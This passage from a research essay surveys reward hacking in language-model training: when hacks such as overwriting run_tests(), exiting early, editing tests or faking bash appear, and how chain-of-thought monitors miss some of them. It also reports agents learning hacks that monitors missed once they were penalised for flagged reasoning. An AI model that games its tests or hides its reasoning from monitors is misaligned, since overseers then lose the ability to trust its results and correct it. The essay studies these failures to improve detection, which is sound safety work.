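| Qwen Team, Qwen3-Coder-Next | Recovering the fix from GitHub | "During later RL stages" | Statement, with performance curves that don't separate hacked from honest solutions |
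| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Special cases for tests and edited tests | Detected late in training, with no date of emergence | Statement made about eighteen months later |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Notes to a reviewer and excessive disclaimers | Within three days of training in February 2026, at an unstated point in the run | Statement, supported by the decision to discard those days |
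| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Getting around network restrictions | None | Measured rate for much of the run combined |
| Anthropic, production environments | Hacks and faulty configurations outpacing repairs | By spring 2026 | Statement about the company's work, not about one run |

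## What does monitoring the chain of thought show about when hacking starts?

Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o as a monitor during OpenAI's frontier run. They gave it each task and a transcript of the agent's attempt, presented as a student's work, and asked whether the student had edited the tests, made them pass without the right functionality, or hardcoded part of the program. GPT-4o wrote an explanation, then gave a verdict of hacked or not hacked. It had no special training for this, and the prompt was the first one the researchers tried.

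The action monitor saw only the agent's tool calls (its commands and file edits) and final output, while the chain-of-thought monitor also saw the agent's written reasoning. Seeing the reasoning matters for a hack like the early exit, because programs sometimes stop early for legitimate reasons. In one rollout with this hack, the agent noted in its chain of thought that the full feature would be hard to write and added, "This is unnatural but tests might pass."

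The reward in the frontier run depended on the result, so writing that it could skip the tests didn't lower the agent's reward, and may even have helped. A language model chooses each word based on the text so far, so it is more likely to skip the tests once it has written that the task is hard and that it could skip them. If the rollout then earns a high reward, training reinforces the remark along with the hack. This is a reason to expect readable plans in the chain of thought, but some hacks may occur without one.

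### How accurate were the monitors?

Recall is the share of actual hacks that a monitor flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are actual hacks. Measuring either requires identifying the hacks independently of the monitor. Baker and colleagues used string matching to do this for the early exit and the skipped tests.

| Monitor | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both hacks | Precision, both hacks |
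|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, actions and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini, actions and chain of thought | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, often gave no verdict at all, so its low recall may come partly from trouble with long prompts.

The precision figures are hard to interpret because the monitors were meant to flag any kind of hack, while the string matching detected only two. A correct flag for decompiling the reference solution therefore counted as a false alarm. Of every 100 flags from the chain-of-thought monitor, 77 matched one of the two strings. The other 23 could be different hacks, honest work or a mixture. The chain-of-thought monitor's precision may be four points lower only because it found more of the other hacks.

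Precision also depends on how common hacking is, which makes the start of hacking harder to date. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of hacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest rollouts. When half of a batch of 256 rollouts hack, it raises about 122 correct flags and 3 false ones. When only one rollout hacks, it raises about one correct flag and five false ones. An engineer who checks a few of those six flags and finds honest code might reasonably ignore the rest, even though the monitor's error rates are the same as they will be when hacking is common.

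*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) avoids the problem with precision by setting each monitor's threshold to flag 2% of honest passing rollouts. It then compares the share of hacks caught when the monitor can see the reasoning with the share caught when the reasoning is hidden. The honest rollouts come from models before the training that taught them to hack, so the false-alarm rate could drift from 2% if honest work looks different later in training.

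OpenAI's monitor, GPT-4o, detected some hacks but wrongly classed them as acceptable. Baker and colleagues show two such rollouts. In one, the agent had also written some correct code, and in the other, GPT-4o treated the skipped tests as covering only optional features. The researchers suggest that a stricter prompt or a majority vote over several readings would help.

The choice of monitor can change the measured onset of a hack, or prevent any onset from being measured. Suppose an engineer calculates t50, the onset measure that Deng and colleagues use, from the monitor's flags. If we ignore false alarms and assume constant recall, the chain-of-thought monitor would flag half of the rollouts once about 54% of them used the early exit. The action monitor would never flag more than 40%, even if every rollout used the early exit, so its flags would never show an onset.

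### Recall that rose during training

In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues found that recall doesn't always stay constant. They trained a less capable model in the same coding environments, where it could edit the unit tests and the testing framework, although the prompt told it not to. They counted a rollout as cheating if its code passed every test but failed at least one after they undid its changes to the tests. This rule misses other hacks, such as hardcoded answers, so it gives only a lower bound on hacking. They found by inspection that editing the tests was the exploit the agent learned most easily.

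The cheating rate rose steadily from early in training, so this hack did not emerge late in the run. This is based on a measured curve, but the written accounts give no step counts. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), plots training in epochs (passes through the training data).

GPT-4o was again the monitor, but it was given only the agent's chain of thought. Its recall rose during training and was close to 1.0 about halfway through. The researchers had not trained or changed the monitor. They attribute the rise to the agent's chain of thought, which increasingly contained explicit plans to hack.

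A related test suggests how openly the agent came to hack. The researchers let it retry a task up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a solution. Midway through training, it often used up all 32 attempts. For the agent to run out of attempts half the time on a given task, the monitor would have to reject about 98% of them.

If a monitor's recall rises during a run, hacking can appear to start later than it actually did. Here is a hypothetical example, which again ignores false alarms.

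| Training step | Rollouts that hack | Monitor's recall | Rollouts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| 60 | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| 100 | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 120 | 55% | 95% | 52% |

The true t50 is step 100, while the rate of flags reaches one half at about step 116. That lag is fairly small, but the flags also exaggerate the growth in hacking. Between steps 20 and 120, the hacking rate grows by a factor of 5.5 and the rate of flags by a factor of 26. An engineer who sees only the flags would report that the hack was almost absent at step 20 and then spread rapidly, even though one rollout in ten already contained it at step 20.

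The lag in OpenAI's experiment may be larger than a developer would see in practice. Edits to a test file are visible in the agent's actions, so a monitor with access to the whole rollout, like the one used in the frontier run, would probably have caught more of the early cheating.

Some of the early cheating may also have been honest error. An agent that changes a test because it wrongly thinks the test is out of date meets the definition of cheating, but its reasoning contains no plan to cheat. In that case, the monitor's later date might be a fair estimate of when deliberate hacking became common. Reading the early rollouts that the monitor missed would help settle this.

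### Hacks that need little reasoning

Some hacks may leave little trace in the chain of thought because they need little reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems that came with a hint. The hint either gave the answer directly or took up to three steps to decode. With the direct hint, the model came close to the maximum reward within a few training steps. It took longer to exploit more complex hints, but eventually reached a similar reward with all of them.

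A 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the chain of thought caught the hacks that needed complex hints but missed the one that used the direct hint. The model learned that hack fastest, so a developer who relied on this monitor would see only the slower hacks and might conclude that hacking takes a while to emerge.

Baker and colleagues similarly report that their monitors were less effective against simple hacks that used special formatting or trigger phrases to fool a reward model, a neural network that scores outputs. But the early exit is also simple, and their chain-of-thought monitor caught 93% of cases. Perhaps the agent wrote more about it because it had to reason about the codebase anyway. The extent to which a monitor's record is biased toward late hacks therefore probably depends on the kind of task.

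### Patching only what the monitor flags

When Baker and colleagues rewarded the less capable model for passing the tests without triggering the monitor, it still learned to hack, in ways that the monitor almost always missed. They worry that patching the bugs a monitor finds could have a similar but much weaker effect. In its frontier runs, OpenAI used flagged rollouts to decide which bugs to investigate and fix first. If the model sometimes hacks without triggering the monitor, those hacks keep earning reward while engineers remove the others.

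Suppose a training environment has two bugs. The agent usually discusses the first in its chain of thought when exploiting it, but never mentions the second. Engineers see flags for the first bug and fix it. Training then reinforces the second hack more strongly, as in the earlier example of sixteen rollouts, and this hack is harder to see.

The effect should be weaker than that of penalising the agent for flagged reasoning, because patching a bug removes the reward for every exploit of it, flagged or not. If the monitor flags nine out of ten early exits, fixing the exit bug also removes the reward for the tenth. Only bugs that the agent exploits almost entirely without being flagged would go unpatched.

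Baker and colleagues found no evidence of this selection effect, but that is only mildly reassuring because the evidence would consist of hacks that their main detector can't see. They also found few coding hacks that the monitor missed, though they describe this as anecdotal and wanted a more systematic study. If the effect does occur, it would add a delay in detection to the delay that patching already causes.

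### Monitorability in larger training runs

The 2025 experiment followed one less capable model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which presents the research in the company's paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, looks at the question more broadly. It defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest in an agent's behaviour, such as whether it hacked a reward or relied on a hint, so monitorability depends on both the agent and the monitor.

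OpenAI built 13 evaluations with 24 environments. Some introduce a change, such as a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. Others test whether the monitor can identify the steps the agent took, or predict a property of the result that researchers can measure independently. The score, which OpenAI calls g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor identifies multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags every rollout therefore scores 1 × 0 = 0.

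The researchers tracked this score over two of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs, where it rose during the early steps and then changed little. They conclude that reinforcement learning at that scale did not materially reduce monitorability. They also note that they had only two runs and that much larger ones might behave differently.

The early rise is consistent with the rising recall in the 2025 experiment, and it suggests that hacks at the start of a run may be the hardest to date from the chain of thought. The link to reward hacking is weak, though, because the score also averages in many other behaviours. Longer reasoning could explain the early rise, since OpenAI found that models with longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, but the post doesn't test this.

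*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the final output. Several frontier models scored highly on both. The Google DeepMind researchers caution that their method measures default behaviour and doesn't replace tests of models that are trying to evade a monitor.

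OpenAI also got more information from finished rollouts by asking the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". Giving the monitor the agent's reasoning about that question improved the monitor's predictions, especially when the original reasoning was short. A developer could try this on old rollouts to look for hacks that the monitor missed. To compare rollouts from different points in training fairly, the developer would need the weights saved at each point, since a later version of the model might answer differently about the same rollout.

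### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, OpenAI had reported lower monitorability for its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). According to the overview, its findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which researchers pushed the model to evade monitors.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a decline in monitorability in standard tests, where nobody asked the model to evade anything. Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths when the monitor saw only the chain of thought. It also scored lower when the monitor saw the full rollout, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in practice. Astra scored higher only when the monitor saw actions and outputs but not the chain of thought.

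Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra more often wrote an empty or nearly empty chain of thought, and the gap narrowed when the researchers compared longer chains of similar length. Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning, which leaves a monitor with only the actions to examine.

The test in the suite closest to reward hacking uses impossible coding tasks. On these tasks, Astra remained harder to monitor than Sol even when both models' reasoning was equally short. OpenAI attributes this mostly to the monitor's boundary between hacking and honest work, and partly to Astra's somewhat more ambiguous wording, which it does not consider clear evidence of deliberate concealment. At longer reasoning lengths, Astra scored slightly higher than Sol, but OpenAI does not count this as a real improvement because the monitor had wrongly flagged some of Sol's rollouts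 for hacks that Sol later undid. Such flags could also make hacking seem to start earlier than it did, if a model often tries a hack and then removes it.

These comparisons are between finished models, so they don't show how Astra's monitorability changed during training. The system card does give a trend for a related property, controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its chain of thought should look like. High controllability is a warning sign because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to avoid a monitor. Astra's controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in previous models.

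If monitorability fell as controllability rose, a monitor's errors would be in the opposite direction from those in the 2025 experiment. Suppose 20% of rollouts contain hacks at one point and the monitor catches 90% of them, so it flags 18% of rollouts. Later, 50% contain hacks and the monitor catches 30% of them, so it flags 15%. The flag rate would fall slightly even though hacking had more than doubled. The monitor might never detect the onset of a hack that first spread in the later period.

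The same problem affects any measure that relies on what the model writes. OpenAI tracked how often Astra reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored, and found that this increased slightly during training, though the increase varied by dataset. This could mean that the model considered its graders more often or that it wrote such thoughts down more often. OpenAI warns that this kind of reasoning may not remain readable in the chain of thought.

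OpenAI is still investigating why controllability rose. It is fairly confident that it placed no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture did not cause the rise. The architecture drew attention because Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without writing it out. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed mainly because other companies might copy and extend the technique, not because it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

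Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) propose an extra stage of training that strengthens the statistical link between a model's reasoning and its output. This stage recovered most or all of the lost monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative through other training. Adding it after reinforcement learning would not make the earlier rollouts easier to read. Adding it partway through might cause a sudden rise in the number of hacks the monitor flags, even if the model was hacking no more than before.

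## When do hacks appear in controlled experiments?

Monitors miss some hacks and flag some legitimate work, so they can be wrong about when a hack appeared. Researchers who plant a loophole themselves avoid most of this problem because they know what the hack looks like before training starts. They can run each program, check whether it uses the loophole, and count the hacks at every training step. Most of them use small models, which makes it practical to repeat a run several times.

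### One loophole in three studies

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) gave the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B medium and hard problems from the coding-practice site LeetCode. The prompt states that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, but it doesn't show the function or mention that the model can replace it. If the model's program defines its own `run_tests()`, that version overwrites the real one, so the model can pass with a test that checks nothing.

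In Wong and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts before training. Training lasted 200 steps of 256 rollouts each. In every run without countermeasures, hacked rollouts began to outnumber correct ones after about 80 to 100 steps, or 20,000 to 26,000 rollouts. This can happen before half of all rollouts are hacks. After training, the model hacked on 79% of the evaluation problems, and on another 14% it wrote a correct program but also defined its own test function.

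Hacking became dominant near the middle of the run but was probably present almost from the beginning. At a rate of 0.09%, a hack or an attempted hack appears about once every four steps with batches of 256 rollouts. Some of those attempts would have failed, so the first successful hack may have come somewhat later.

Some of the hacks may also reflect confusion about what `run_tests()` was for. When the prompt explained that the function raises an error if a test fails, the final hacking rate was only about 21%. This was a single run, though, and the model still clearly learned the hack.

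Wu and Tang used nearly the same environment, including the function name, with the same number of steps and rollouts. Their models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, tried to hack from the first step, went back to honest work, and adopted a working hack after about step 25. The early attempts mostly failed because the models wrote tests with real checks that their programs couldn't pass. The later tests printed the results instead of checking them, so they always passed.

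Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts between steps 10 and 25 taught the models what kind of output would pass. A simpler possibility is that a few of the early rewrites already used print statements, and training amplified these once they earned reward. Counting the print-based tests in the first ten steps would help decide between the two explanations.

The length of the honest phase depended on how much reward honest work earned. When Wu and Tang switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and did return. They then kept the easier problems but limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner the hack took over in both models. This second test is more convincing because the problems stay the same and only the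 weight of honest success changes. The results imply that being good enough at the task can by itself delay a hack or prevent it.

### What moves the onset

Deng and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment often enough to measure what affects when hacking begins. Their SimHack dataset contains 325 runs, 19.3 million rollouts and 33 recipes. A recipe consists of a starting model, the training tasks, their order, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. In 305 runs, Qwen3-0.6B or Qwen3-4B could overwrite `run_tests()`.

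The other 20 runs used a loophole that Deng and colleagues call Lazy. The prompt asks for the most minimalist code that passes the examples shown, and passing those examples is enough for full reward. They count a program as a hack only if it passes every example and fails every hidden test. A program that memorises the examples but passes one hidden test by luck doesn't count, so the true hacking rate may be higher.

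Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacks more often before training doesn't always reach the onset sooner. Some starting models with a higher initial rate took much longer, and some that rarely hacked at first quickly learned to do it most of the time. Even with the same starting model, the onset moved when the researchers changed the learning rate, the order of the tasks or the number of rollouts per task.

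More rollouts per task moved the onset to an earlier training step, presumably because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack. But raising the number per task from 16 to 64 also increases the size of each step from 256 rollouts to 1,024, so an onset that is earlier in steps can be later in rollouts. For example, if the onset moved from step 120 to step 60, it would come after half as many steps but twice as many rollouts (61,440 instead of 30,720).

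Deng and colleagues' results suggest indirectly that a lower learning rate can keep hacking from reaching onset, the point where half of the rollouts hack. When a run never reaches onset, they record its last step instead. For the Qwen3-4B recipe with a learning rate less than half the default, both of their prediction methods have an error of exactly zero, probably because none of these runs reached onset and both methods gave the last step as their prediction.

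The recipe also affected how much the onset varied between repeat runs. The error in predicting five runs from five others averaged 24%, but it ranged from about 9% when the easiest tasks came first to about 45% when the tasks most prone to hacking came last. Wong and colleagues saw even larger differences when they tried countermeasures. Most runs either avoided hacking entirely or ended with hacking rates of 40% to 60%, and both outcomes sometimes occurred under the same set-up. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 paper that also trains Qwen3-4B in an environment where it can overwrite the tests, likewise lists variability between runs as a challenge.

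One of those countermeasures used a perfect detector to remove every successful hack from the update. Hacking still rose slowly, to 0.9%, possibly because the detector let through correct programs that came with a rigged test. These programs earned full reward, so training could still reinforce rigging tests.

### How SimHack predicts an onset

SimHack is a simulator that predicts the onset without training the model in question. For each task, it keeps three probabilities: that a rollout is correct, that it is a hack, and that it is anything else. At each simulated step, it draws random outcomes for the tasks in the batch and uses them to update the probabilities for all tasks:

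Sₜ₊₁ ∝ α(Bₜ) ⊙ Sₜ + β(Bₜ)

Here Sₜ is the table of probabilities at step t and Bₜ is the batch of outcomes. The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries in two tables, and ∝ means the results are rescaled so each task's probabilities add up to 1. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies. The term β adds to them directly, so a successful hack on one task can make hacking more likely on another that wasn't in the batch.

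The working version applies this rule to log-odds instead of probabilities. Let Δₜ be the amount by which training has changed the log-odds of hacking on a task, relative to the "anything else" outcome. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over several steps, the update is

Δₜ₊₁ = (1 + ηₜAₜ) Δₜ + ηₜbₜ

where ηₜ follows the learning rate, and Aₜ and bₜ depend on the outcomes in the batch. Each outcome counts according to its score relative to the others on the same task, as in GRPO.

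Suppose a model initially solves a task 30% of the time, hacks 1% of the time and otherwise fails. If training raises Δ from 0 to 2 while the log-odds of a correct solution stay the same, the hacking rate rises from 1% to about 7%. It reaches 36% when Δ is 4 and 60% when Δ is 5. A fairly steady increase in Δ can therefore leave hacking rare for a long time before it suddenly becomes common.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator, SimHack, to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B and used it to predict when hacking would begin under eight recipes for Qwen3-4B. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering of the recipes. Predicting from five real runs of each recipe did worse, with a 24% error and a correlation of 0.67. Simulation also used less compute. The ten small runs took about 133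 GPU-hours in total, while each run of the larger model took about 49, and the alternative needed five of these per recipe.

The 11.3% average error includes the recipe with zero error. Without that recipe, the average rises to 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs, so SimHack still has the lower error. The result is impressive given that the larger model has almost seven times as many parameters, but the tasks and the loophole were the same for both models.

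SimHack can also predict the spread only of hacks that are already known, so it can't warn developers about one that nobody has seen. Deng and colleagues estimated the starting probabilities from 1,024 attempts at each of 992 problems. This took about a million attempts, roughly twenty times as many as in a 200-step training run. If a hack never appeared on a problem, they replaced its estimated probability of zero with a small positive number. For a hack that the model had never produced on any problem, the predicted onset would depend partly on the number they chose.

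### Task orders that delay hacking

Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four task orders that they expected to delay hacking, then compared them in real runs with four simpler orders: random, easiest tasks first, most hack-prone tasks first, and most hack-prone tasks last. On average, runs with the chosen orders took 96.6% more steps to reach the onset of hacking. The true delay could be larger if some runs never reached the onset, since these count as reaching it at their last step.

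The delay didn't come from learning less, since the share of correct programs without hacks before the onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms with the chosen orders.

Training on the easiest tasks first, a common practice, made hacks appear earlier than many of the other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard tasks for later, when honest solutions are rare and hacks have little to compete with. This explanation fits the experiment in which Wu and Tang limited the reward from honest solutions. It also suggests that a developer who saves the hardest tasks for the end might see a hack spread when training reaches those tasks, and conclude that long training caused it.

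The simulator can also estimate which tasks do most to spread hacking to others. It ranked a grid-colouring problem highest, for which the model had written out the answers for three grid sizes and returned zero for everything else. At the start of the Lazy runs, such memorised answers were much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples, but they came to dominate training, so an engineer could not have identified the main problem from initial frequency alone.

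### How much does the starting frequency matter?

Prime Intellect's experiments with secretly rewarded words seem at first to contradict the finding that the initial hacking rate doesn't determine when a hack emerges. Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word. The more often the model used the rewarded word before training, the sooner that word appeared in half of the outputs.

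| Rewarded word | Outputs containing it before training | Training steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

The two results are compatible. Prime Intellect changed only the word and kept the model, task and settings the same, whereas Deng and colleagues compared different starting models. The starting frequency can be a good guide when everything else is equal but a poor one when comparing models.

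The figures for the rarest words are also less certain than they look. The percentages for "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" match one, two and three occurrences in 640 outputs. If Prime Intellect measured them that way, chance could easily have changed their order. The general pattern doesn't depend on that order, because "forgotten" and "midnight" are clearly more common than all three and took over much sooner.

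In another set of runs, Prime Intellect always rewarded the word "silver" but varied how hard it was to earn the ordinary reward for following a list of writing instructions. When the model had to satisfy every instruction at once, it almost never earned this reward, and "silver" took over at step 38. When the instructions were so easy that the model earned the full reward from the start, "silver" took over at about step 50. When the model could improve gradually, "silver" took longer to take over, up to 77 steps.

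This agrees with Wu and Tang that hacking spreads faster when honest work earns little reward. It adds that hacking can also spread faster when the model has already mastered the task, because the model has nothing left to gain from doing it better. Each condition seems to have had only one run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Hacks that begin before reinforcement learning

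A hack that appears during reinforcement learning may have begun earlier. Khalifa and colleagues tested this in Countdown-Code, the environment where a model can edit both an arithmetic puzzle and its test. They first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzles.

They then trained the models that had resisted to imitate 15,599 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, a common way to filter such data. But o4-mini sometimes rewrote the test when it couldn't solve a puzzle, and these solutions passed too. About 1.2% of the examples, fewer than 200, were hacks.

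After this supervised fine-tuning, the models still hacked close to 0% of the time. Several then learned to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. During training, the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90%, while those of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20% and that of Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the data for Qwen2.5-7B and repeated the reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero for the whole run. This is the best evidence that the examples caused the hacking. In their separate test with 2,000 examples, three smaller models began to hack later when 5% of the examples were hacks than when 10% or 20% were.

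Qwen2.5-7B learned to hack from o4-mini's examples, but it hacked very little at the start of reinforcement learning and a great deal later. A developer who saw only the reinforcement learning could easily conclude that the model had discovered the hack during that run. Qwen2.5-7B also used o4-mini's method, which was to rewrite the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack without such examples, changed the puzzle's target number.

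In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether a model that learns to hack also becomes misaligned in other ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reproduced the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In both experiments, the researchers deliberately told the model about the hacks, either in the prompt or in invented documents that it trained on beforehand. This shortens the search for a hack, so the resulting curves are a poor guide to how long a model would take to find one by itself.

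The reproduction used three systemic hacks, including `sys.exit(0)` and an object that compares as equal to everything. When the prompt described the hacks but told the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack under most settings. Golechha and colleagues also tried six wordings of the prompt with the smallest model, which learned to hack soonest when asked to and latest when told not to.

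The documents had a weaker effect. Before reinforcement learning, the models could often name the hacks when asked general questions about reward hacking, but they very rarely used them. During reinforcement learning, both Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, learned to hack in both runs, while neither of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, did so in either run. Knowing about a hack was therefore not enough to make a model use it, at least over the length of these runs.

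In some longer runs, a model learned to hack, its reward then collapsed to almost nothing, and it later learned to hack again, more robustly. Golechha and colleagues don't know why. The onset t50 marks only the first rise. A developer who kept rollouts from only the second half of such a run would report a late hack, even though it had first appeared earlier.

### Slow and absent hacking

Researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI had trouble getting models to hack in an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, described in *Investigating reward hacking*. They trained mainly Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B and tried many variations of the training method. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about a fifth as fast as the reward. Even that overstates the hacking, because the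 measure also counted honest attempts whose bugs the weak tests missed.

EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't readily generalize hacking from one problem to another. In a fine-tuning experiment, it trained models on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. Without being asked to hack, GPT-OSS-20B used the new exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen3-32B used them in less than 5%.

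The model family can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite `run_tests()` in every run that Wong and colleagues left without countermeasures. The difference between the environments probably matters more. Overwriting `run_tests()` is a systemic hack that works across problems, whereas EleutherAI's problems have 26 types of exploit, so a success on one problem may not help on the next. Training Qwen3-8B on EleutherAI's problems with only one type of exploit available would test this directly.

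GPT-OSS-120B also behaved differently in different experiments. In the UK reproduction, it didn't learn to hack from documents alone. But in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov used no documents, and it found its first hacks "pretty easily". So did Kimi K2.5, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Yudelson and Ivanov trained both models on a varied set of coding environments and ordered the tasks to encourage exploration, which may have helped. They don't say at which training step the first hacks appeared. They also report hearing that Anthropic had found it very hard to get Claude to discover hacks without documents or prompting.

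Kimi K2.5 never found a hack in the environment that uses real software repairs. Yudelson and Ivanov think this may be because the model hacked less to begin with and because they struggled to find good training settings for it. Since a hack can fail to appear because training worked badly, its absence is weak evidence that a better run would not produce one.

Their most relevant environment for studying late hacks was one where they tried to ensure that no single hack would work on every task. Some tasks had tests that the model couldn't overwrite or memorise. GPT-OSS-120B eventually got around this by replacing `bash`, the program that runs commands, with a fake that always reports success. Kimi K2.5 also found a hack that worked on every task. Neither hack had become dominant by the end of training, although Yudelson and Ivanov think they might have with more training. Developers report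 a similar pattern in large runs, with simple hacks first and a more general one later, but this evidence is anecdotal without a step number showing when the general hacks appeared.

### How often is hacking late?

| Experiment | Model | Loophole | Runs | When hacking took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Overwriting the tests | Three per set-up | Steps 80 to 100 of 200 |
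| Wu and Tang | Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-3B | Overwriting the tests | Five per model | After about step 25 of 200 |
| Deng and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B | Overwriting the tests, or memorising examples | 305 and 20 | Depends on the recipe |
| Prime Intellect | Llama-3.2-1B | Secretly rewarded word | Apparently one per word | From step 0 to beyond step 100 |
| Khalifa and colleagues, no fine-tuning | Eight models | Editing the puzzle or its test | One curve per model | Two models learned to hack |
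| Khalifa and colleagues, after fine-tuning | Models that had resisted | Editing the puzzle or its test | One curve per model | Began within 100 steps in several models |
| Golechha and colleagues, documents only | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Three hacks that work on any task | Two per model | Olmo 3 learned to hack, GPT-OSS did not |
| EleutherAI | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B | 26 types of exploit | Many variations | Very slowly, if at all |
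| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5 | Many | Not stated | First hacks found easily, no step number |

In these experiments, hacking usually becomes common within about 100 steps or not at all. The main exception is Beigi and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model, which reached hacking in half of its rollouts only after step 180. OpenAI's less capable model, by contrast, hacked increasingly often from early in training. Few hacks clearly stay rare for most of a run and then become common.

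Whether an onset counts as late depends heavily on when the researchers stop training. Wong and colleagues would have reported that Qwen3-4B doesn't learn the hack if they had ended their runs at step 75, and its onset at step 90 would look early in a run of 2,000 steps. The training curves also don't show whether the models that never hacked would have done so in longer runs.

Researchers also favour experiments in which hacking appears early. Wong and colleagues wanted an environment where a small model learns to hack on an affordable budget, so a hack that took 5,000 steps to spread would have been no use to them. EleutherAI moved from reinforcement learning to fine-tuning when hacking proved too slow. Developers' reports are biased towards late hacks, so frontier models could appear to hack later than small models even if both followed the same pattern.

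### From small models to frontier runs

The small experiments are most useful for showing what can make hacks appear earlier or later. In several of them, hacks spread sooner when honest work earned little reward. This is likely to hold for larger models too, because it follows from how the algorithm compares rollouts. Task order probably also has an effect in larger models, although the best order may be different.

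The step numbers are much less likely to carry over. A model can overwrite `run_tests()` in a single reply by defining one short function, whereas recovering a fix from GitHub, as Qwen3-Coder-Next did, takes several commands. Wong et al. and Deng et al. also turned off the models' reasoning to save computing time. In none of these experiments did engineers patch hacks as they appeared.

A small experiment could also easily end before a rare hack had a chance to spread. A run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts each has about 51,000 rollouts. In such a run, a hack that succeeded as rarely as Claude Mythos Preview's way around network restrictions, about 0.01% of the time, would occur only about five times if its rate never changed.

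An experiment that better resembled a frontier run would be longer and would contain two loopholes, one easy and one hard. The researchers would leave both open in half of the runs and close the easy one partway through the others. If the hard hack took over only in the runs where they closed the easy loophole, patching would explain why it appeared late. If it took over at about the same step in both groups, the delay would more likely come from the time the model needs to find and learn the hack.

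## Why would a hack appear only after long training?

An experiment with an easy and a hard loophole would test whether patching delays a hack, but a hack could also appear late for other reasons. The policy may produce the hack so rarely that training hardly ever has an example to reinforce. The hack may need a skill that the policy hasn't learned yet. The run may introduce harder tasks late, so that honest work no longer gets much reward. Or the policy may have been hacking for a long time without anyone noticing.

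Several of these explanations can apply to the same hack, but they call for different precautions. An engineer can look for a rare hack before training by sampling more rollouts, but this won't find a hack that needs a skill the model doesn't have yet.

### Waiting for the first example

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy actually does. Suppose each rollout contains a particular hack with probability p = 0.00001, or one in 100,000, and each training step has 1,024 rollouts. The chance that a step contains at least one hack is

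1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.0102,

or about 1%. The average wait is the reciprocal, about 98 steps, which is roughly 100,000 rollouts.

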